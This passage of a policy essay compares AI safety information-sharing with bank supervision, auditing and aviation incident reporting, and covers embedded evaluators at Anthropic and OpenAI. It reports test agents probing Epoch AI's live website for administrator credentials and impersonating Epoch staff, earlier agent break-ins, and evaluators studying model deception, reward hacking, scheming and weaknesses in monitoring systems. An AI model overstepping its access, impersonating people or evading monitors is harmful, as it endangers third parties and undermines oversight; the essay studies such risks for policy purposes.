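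The White House soon reversed its policy. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the UK early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The December results suggest that the institute's access to OpenAI's models has continued. The institute said it also planned to run Zero Energy on other companies' models.

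The White House was able to interrupt the UK institute's agreements with developers without being a party to them and without a law. A voluntary agreement gives an institute access only while the developer is willing and the developer's government doesn't object. Testing after the American agencies might not have mattered much if they had passed their results to the UK. But the American institute was publishing no assessments when the policy came in, so the UK could have ended up with neither the model nor a report on it.

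### The US–China channel and the Paris call

At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. If an AI agent built in one country attacked a hospital in the other, a quick message might stop the victim's government from treating the incident as a deliberate attack by a state. A second meeting on AI was due in November. Neither government appears to have announced using the channel.

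Lee and Hedlin argue that getting the information is harder than sharing it. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't oblige them to notify regulators either. The president's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents but isn't a regulator. China's government has plenty of power over technology companies, but several ministries and agencies divide that power. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

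They also write that China has no specialised central body for AI safety, whereas CEPA's article lists China among the countries with a national institute. The two sources probably differ on what counts as a national institute, since in 2025 China set up an association of existing universities and research organisations instead of a new agency. It is therefore unclear which Chinese body would examine an incident before the government decided whether to report it through the channel.

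In November, six governments and ten companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit, the governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of their frontier models and to follow common technical standards.

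The six governments that signed do not include the United States, China or the United Kingdom, and Google and Meta have not signed either. The non-signatories include the countries with the two largest institute budgets in this account and two of the four developers in the July incidents. BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. There is also no public evidence that any signatory has warned another under the agreement. The promise of early warnings would be easier to judge if it specified who must receive them and how quickly.

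### How bank supervisors share secrets

Bank supervisors have had the same difficulty for much longer, because a large bank operates in many countries, each supervisor sees part of it, and the details are confidential. In 1974 the failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, left banks abroad waiting for money it owed them. Central banks responded by creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee has no legal power over its members, so they agree on standards that each country puts into its own law.

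For an individual bank, supervisors can form a supervisory college. The supervisor from the bank's home country normally chairs it, and supervisors from countries where the bank does a lot of business attend as hosts. A modern college typically shares confidential data as follows:

1. The members sign an agreement on what they will share, in ordinary times and in an emergency.
2. Each one confirms that its law protects the others' data from disclosure, and that it will use the data only for supervision.
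3. The home supervisor collects information on the whole bank and circulates it, often through a secure website. A small core group may see more than the wider membership.
4. A member that wants to pass information to anyone else asks the supervisor who supplied it.

An early college of supervisors, formed to oversee the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), failed badly. BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg and main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 different accounting firms audited the two subsidiaries. Luxembourg was formally the home supervisor, though almost all the bank's business was elsewhere and Luxembourg's small agency couldn't supervise it properly. Supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland therefore began meeting as a college in 1988, and others joined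 later.

The supervisors exchanged information, but none of them took responsibility for examining BCCI as a whole. Much of what they discussed came from the bank's own accounts, which were false. BCCI hid losses by moving money between its parts, so a supervisor who looked at one part could easily miss them. The US Federal Reserve wasn't a member of the supervisors' group, even though BCCI secretly controlled a large bank in Washington. A US Senate inquiry later criticised the Bank of England for trying to arrange a quiet restructuring after it learned of serious problems in 1990.

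An investigation exposed the full fraud. In March 1991 the Bank of England used its legal powers to order a report from the accountants Price Waterhouse, who delivered it in June. Supervisors in several countries closed the bank on 5 July.

The Basel Committee tightened its rules the following year. Under the new rules, every international bank should have a capable home supervisor responsible for the whole group. Home and host supervisors should both consent before a bank opens an office abroad, and the home supervisor should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign offices. If a bank doesn't meet these standards, the host supervisor can restrict it or keep it out. A 1991 US law required foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening branches, and a 1995 EU directive required auditors to report serious concerns to supervisors.

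The American official who wanted US agencies to test American models first was proposing something similar to bank supervision, where the supervisor in a bank's home country usually leads. But the home supervisor is also expected to keep supervisors in host countries informed, and a host supervisor that isn't satisfied can refuse the bank entry. The UK institute has no such power over models, though the European Commission comes closer because the EU's AI Act allows it to order a general-purpose model off the market.

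A small college of institutes for each developer might suit confidential AI data better than the ten-member network does. The American, British and European institutes could share findings on one company's unreleased models under common secrecy rules, and give the other members a less detailed version. But if none of them had a legal right to inspect the company's records, they would be pooling only what it had chosen to show them, as supervisors of the bank BCCI did. This could fail even if the company were honest, because it might not have searched its own logs.

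## External auditors: access, independence and what they may pass on

Price Waterhouse exposed the fraud at BCCI because the Bank of England had the legal power to order a report on BCCI's records. Most outside auditors of AI developers have no such legal backing. Their contract with the developer determines what they can see and limits whom they can tell.

### What different kinds of access reveal

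In the simplest arrangement, an evaluator gets a short time with a nearly finished model, through much the same interface that customers use. The evaluator can find that the model sometimes deceives its users, but usually needs the training data to find out why. To find out whether the model has also deceived the company's staff, the evaluator needs the logs of internal use.

METR has had access to both unreleased models and developers' internal monitoring systems. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Customers don't use these monitoring systems, so testing a released model would not have revealed the flaws.

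Deeper access usually comes with stricter confidentiality. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without its consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Technology companies put similar clauses in most of their contracts. These clauses cause more trouble in AI, because readers may need information that a developer regards as a trade secret to judge whether its model is dangerous.

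Some redactions matter little. Sato, a METR employee, listed what the public version of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check this themselves.

METR later gave readers more information. Anthropic showed it the full text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) judged the redactions in the public version against four criteria and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but METR had read them and could object.

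METR has criticised companies that have given it confidential access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claims about the danger of AI systems doing AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) may be the most useful precedent for sharing between developers. It covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve it. A report like this lets each developer learn about problems at its rivals without approaching them.

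### Transluce's terms at OpenAI

Few evaluators publish their terms in detail, but Transluce did in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce planned to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

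| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Material | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with the raw reasoning text they produce; selected internal tests; many transcripts from earlier training and testing; documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe |
| Further requests | Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. |
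| Staff | OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Money | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. |
| Public report | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The report can't include results on internal-only models. |
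| Full report | Goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Disputes | Go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. |

Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's tests misses a certain kind of lie, and that an internal model tells such lies. Transluce can put both findings in the full report, but it can't publish the internal model's results. It can publicly describe the test's weakness if it has evidence from a released model and OpenAI doesn't have the details redacted. Anthropic's tests might have the same weakness, and the UK institute might want to check other models for such lies. The published terms name no government body and no other developer as a recipient, so Anthropic and the institute would have to rely on the public version unless OpenAI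 chose to warn them.

The restriction on internal models is serious. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal model, so an evaluator working under these terms could not have published its results on that model. Developers have a reason to protect unreleased products, but a model can do damage while only its developer is using it, and the public can't learn about that danger from tests of a different model.

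Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals is more promising. It shows readers where to be cautious and makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse a reasonable request, though it doesn't get Transluce any more material. Transluce can also say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which has the same benefits.

### The pledge of employee-like access

The pilot followed a broader promise of access. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called for developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. People now call such teams embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access that day. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and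 OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

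Anthropic gave a METR team access ten days later. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses. It adds that employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

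METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In October, METR was the only evaluator with these rights at Anthropic, and the only one in the top of the company's three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but get less information. In the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. That may prevent mistakes, but a new evaluator would also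 have to please Anthropic before it could criticise the company freely.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. The table shows everyone the two companies had named as embedded evaluators by then.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without prior approval, subject to narrow redactions |
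| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices | Access and reporting still under discussion in October |
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
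| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests | Six weeks; no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | OpenAI | Models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to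 more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. In October METR wrote that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

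Apollo also can't publish information from talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo can't see the relevant records, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain limits on its conclusions as essential to the pilot.

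The same blogger welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Checking this was the main purpose of the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed. An assessor could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent without learning that managers had ignored the results.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees will probably remember the dismissals when deciding whether to mention a problem to an Apollo researcher.

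Developers fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to a competitor. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under the second measure, an evaluator such as METR, which has work at both companies, could still send a separate team to each. But if the teams couldn't compare findings, nobody would have the view across companies that allowed Irregular to see a pattern in July.

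### Laws and pledges that call for audits

Embedded evaluators work inside these companies because the companies invited them. Lawmakers have started to give audits a firmer legal basis, but the rules differ on who must follow them and who sees the results.

The White House Accord of 29 September is the most widely signed commitment and the least specific. It asks developers to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but its single page doesn't explain how the reviews should work, so access and reporting depend on each company's contracts. OpenAI has said that its November programme supports its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under that programme, a board committee receives Transluce's full report, while the public and the government that organised the Accord receive only an edited version.

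Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backs the federal bill. Either measure would stop a developer from ending outside scrutiny whenever it became inconvenient. Their effect on information sharing would depend largely on whether a public authority receives the full findings, including parts the developer considers confidential. With only a summary, the authority might not learn enough to warn anyone else.

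Under the 2025 text of California's bill AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and accept complaints about their misconduct. Auditors would give their reports to the companies they audited, and the state would not learn their findings from the register.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. The missing pieces she listed include a duty to fix what auditors find and channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed safety checks. An auditor that discovers a dangerous flaw shortly before a release can complain to the developer's board, but it may not be free to tell the national institute unless its contract or a law allows it.

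### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, in September, doesn't fully fit the spirit of these criteria. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies have had a joint business group since their partnership of December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms. In a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators set minimum conditions for their work and argue against significant commercial ties of this kind.

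Goodfire also has close links to the company it examines. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. METR and Transluce are less closely tied to the developers they examine. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. Both still need the developers' permission to do the work, so an evaluator can lose its access even if it takes no money from developers.

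The best experiment on how much this matters took place in factories. From 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes:

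- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings wrongly showed that a plant was within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report.

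Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

I think the finding about incentives should transfer to AI, because the conflict of interest is the same. The effect is much less likely to be the same size. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that at least one AI evaluator will publish an unwelcome conclusion under the present system, whereas many of Gujarat's auditors reported whatever number kept the plant out of trouble.

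The remedies would also need some changes. Central payment is the easiest to copy, since developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the evaluators. Random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms that could measure smoke. These organisations also have different specialities, so it would be a waste to assign a biosecurity group at random to investigate deception. A public body could still choose among the qualified evaluators, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

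Back-checks would work for some AI tests. If an auditor misreported one result in ten, a second team that repeated 20 tests chosen at random would have an 88% chance of catching at least one false report. This assumes that an honest repeat gives the same result, which is often untrue for tests of agents. The second team could instead check the stored transcripts, which would reveal generous scoring but not whether the first team had chosen the wrong tests.

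The experiment is less informative about access. Gujarat's auditors could put a probe in the chimney but failed to report what it measured, whereas an honest AI auditor can still miss a problem if the developer doesn't provide the relevant logs. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine or close a plant, which may be why the plants reduced their pollution. More truthful AI audits might do little to change developers' behaviour if nobody with similar powers read them.

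### When testers cause the incident

Auditors can also create security risks, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A test can also harm someone who never agreed to take part. The July break-ins during Irregular's tests happened partly because an invented company name matched a real web address. In October, the testing company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a real research organisation. The problems didn't exist, so the task was impossible, and Trajectory Labs had instructed the agents never to give up.

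GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and restricted evaluation logs. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a message line to the agents. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch employees or as auditors entitled to the data. They had also sent 36,411 requests to a decoy interface. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first incident.

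Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the standard safeguards on, but Epoch did not independently verify this. Google would need both Epoch's traffic records and Trajectory Labs' account of the test to judge whether its safeguards had failed or the instructions had made this behaviour likely. Google could also argue that this was not a "control incident" under the October practices, because the testers had told the agents to get the answers. It's debatable, though, whether an order to get the answers and never stop covers impersonating Epoch's staff.

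A tester could avoid much of this by using a copy of the website, or by getting the owner's permission and agreeing in advance how to stop the test. Contracts could also let testers give victims urgent warnings without the developer's consent. The published terms for embedded evaluators mostly concern what an auditor may reveal about the developer, and a company that an agent attacks during a test is not a party to them. If such a contract treated the identity of an unreleased model as confidential, the tester might need the developer's consent before telling the victim what had attacked it. An exception for urgent warnings would reveal little that a rival could use.

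## Pooling confidential reports through a neutral body

People can learn from many small failures only if somebody collects the records and those who made the mistakes are willing to send them in. Since 1976, US aviation has used a neutral intermediary that takes confidential reports, removes the names and passes on the lessons. The intermediary has no power to punish anyone.

### One pilot's report

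In April 2024 a pilot was following the Potomac River towards a runway at Washington's Reagan National Airport when the cockpit's collision warning system sounded and showed a helicopter about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not mentioned the helicopter and the pilot never saw it, but the plane landed safely. The pilot reported the episode to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and suggested keeping arriving planes farther from helicopters on the river. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of a crash at the same airport nine months later, includes the pilot's account.

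Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all file reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter sends a form online or by post, with identifying details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. They group it with other reports of the same event, and may phone the reporter with questions.
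3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes all identifying details from the record and destroys the original.
5. Reports that analysts have studied in detail go into a public database.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some organisations choose to. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway.

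The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. From 2014 to 2019 it received between 90,100 and 107,879 a year. The annual total fell to 65,656 in 2020, during the pandemic, but had recovered to 106,087 by 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025. Few reports lead directly to an alert. By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. The pilots' association AOPA said in 2018 that about 7% of reports reached the public database.

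Reporters get some protection in return. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for a violation if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

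The FAA can still formally find that the person broke a rule. A separate regulation, quoted in Angle of Attack's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. Neither promise covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards ASRS reports of these to the relevant agency with the reporter's name on them.

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies 300 feet too high and reports it the next day. If the FAA finds the error in radar records, it can open a case and record a violation, but it won't suspend the pilot's licence. This promise binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the pilot or an injured passenger from suing.

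### Why NASA holds the reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's aviation safety reporting system, airlines had no system for passing such details to each other.

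The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975. According to an early FAA circular, it soon decided that the programme would work better if NASA received and analysed the raw reports, because this would keep reporters anonymous. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme. NASA employed researchers who studied human error and had no authority over pilots' licences. The FAA pays NASA to run the system, but NASA funds the director's post to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2017). The programme told AOPA in 2018 that no reporter's identity had ever been revealed.

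*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. The two goals tend to require opposite designs, since people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both therefore usually needs separate systems. The FAA, for example, requires air traffic controllers to report certain events and also has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

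Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. Between 1988 and 2024 the system received only 33 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near Reagan National, fewer than one a year. Radar recorded far more, partly because pilots can't report aircraft they didn't notice.

### Pooling company data

Aircraft record much of what happens on every flight, so the recordings can capture events that pilots miss. Airlines didn't want to give these recordings to their rivals or their regulator. In 2007 the FAA and the industry created Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools the data through MITRE, a non-profit.

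MITRE receives flight recordings and staff reports from airlines, removes identifying details and combines the records with radar, weather and airport data. Each airline can then compare its record with the other members' combined record without seeing any rival's data. A joint team from government and industry uses the results to choose safety measures. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Confidentiality has drawbacks, though. PSA, a regional airline, told the NTSB that new data took three to six months to appear, and the NTSB can get pooled data only under an agreement with the programme's board.

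In 2018, carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, set up a similar arrangement called the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). MITRE again holds the data. One of its first questions was whether automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. Answering it required both police reports, which identify the cars in a crash but usually not their optional equipment, and manufacturers' records, which show what was fitted to each car but not whether it later crashed.

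For a study published in 2022, eight carmakers supplied equipment records for about 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020, and MITRE matched them with police reports from 13 states. Because some cars are driven more than others, the analysts compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind, which their own brakes can't prevent. Cars with automatic braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front, and 53% fewer that caused injuries. A warning alone reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 16%. A second study, in 2025, found that the reduction from automatic braking grew from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models.

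Careful drivers may be more likely to buy a car with automatic braking, so the braking system may not account for the whole difference. The published figures also combine all the carmakers, so although they show that automatic braking works, a buyer can't use them to find out whose works best. Developers could use an AI equivalent to learn which kind of safeguard reduces incidents, but a national institute couldn't use it to find out which developer has the weakest one.

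### Keeping safety records out of court

An AI developer's main legal worry is that a plaintiff will demand its internal records, and neither the FAA's promise nor MITRE's confidentiality agreements would necessarily protect against that. American hospitals had the same worry about medical errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send confidential reports to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that analyses them.

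The Act protects "patient safety work product". This includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organisation, the organisation's own analysis, and the hospital's internal deliberations about what to report. Nobody can obtain this material through a lawsuit or use it as evidence, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime that a court has reviewed privately. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it can face a fine.

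The protection doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original records. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows the dose, but generally can't get the hospital's later analysis of why two bottles with similar labels were on the same shelf. The patient can therefore still prove what happened, and the hospital can warn others about the labels.

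In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation, and that almost all of those hospitals found it valuable. The Act also called for a network of databases to combine reports from across the country, but the department didn't publish the first data until 2019, 14 years later.

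The rules needed to run the system weren't finished until late 2008. After that, many hospitals and patient safety organisations kept recording events in their own formats, and had to convert those records to the government's standard forms before anyone could combine them. Patient safety organisations had to remove identifying details from any data they sent to the national database, but they didn't have to send any. A hospital could therefore get useful advice from its patient safety organisation without any of its data reaching the database.

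Courts have also disagreed about what the Act protects. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use it to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. Under federal guidance issued in 2016, the Act likewise doesn't protect records a hospital creates to meet other legal duties. A similar law for AI would have to make the same distinction. It wouldn't protect an incident report that California requires, but it could protect the developer's analysis of the cause.

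A law like the Patient Safety Act would go further than McGregor's advice to work through company lawyers, because companies could share lessons with outsiders without losing legal protection. It would also hide some analysis from people the AI system had harmed, so the original logs should remain available to them.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac near Reagan National, killing all 67 people on board. ASIAS analysts then reviewed radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

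FlightGlobal (2025) quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the figure came from a voluntary reporting system the FAA could have used at any time. But the final report attributes it to radar data, which nobody had routinely analysed in this way before the crash.

The large number also makes the airspace look more dangerous than it was. Many of these encounters may have been permitted, because a helicopter pilot who could see a plane was allowed to keep clear of it by eye. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, which is still about two a month beside a busy airport.

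Several organisations had part of the evidence, according to the NTSB.

| Organisation | What it had | Why it missed the danger or didn't act |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic managers | Radar data, reports from controllers, and 874 encounters around the airport that software flagged between June 2022 and May 2025 | Reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near collision. |
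| ASIAS | Radar data, and collision alarms from member airlines | Nobody was actively monitoring the radar data for close encounters. |
| PSA Airlines | Its pilots' reports, its own collision alarms and pooled airline data | It had no access to the radar data on how close aircraft came. |
| US Army | A near-miss system with no reports from the area | It did not take part in ASIAS or ask for FAA data, and it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. |
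| Airport tower controllers | Daily experience and a near collision in 2013 | They recognised the danger, but FAA management did not adopt their proposals. |

When two aircraft are about to collide, an airliner's warning system tells the pilots to climb or descend. It does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, because an abrupt manoeuvre near the ground is dangerous. Planes near Reagan National received 13.9 of them per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. That rate looked reassuring, but it was little guide to the final part of the approach, where the collision took place. The system gives milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport weren't set up to save them for analysis.

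People also disagreed about what counted as a close encounter. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that no standard definition existed and that successive estimates had conflicted. One organisation could count hundreds a month and another a handful.

The Army could have found a different warning by monitoring its own flights. An analysis after the crash found that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of river had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Defence Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund the monitoring.

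More data wouldn't have helped the tower controllers. After the 2013 near collision, their working group proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the airport. The FAA didn't adopt the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group then asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

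Congress apparently didn't know about the FAA's records of near misses when it added ten daily flights at the Washington, D.C. airport in 2024, according to Marshall Independent's *Close calls at Washington D.C. airport raise questions about why changes weren’t* (2025).

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review routes and data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. The statement lists the lack of effective data sharing later, as a contributing factor. That order seems right, because the FAA had access to more of the evidence than anyone else and still missed the danger.

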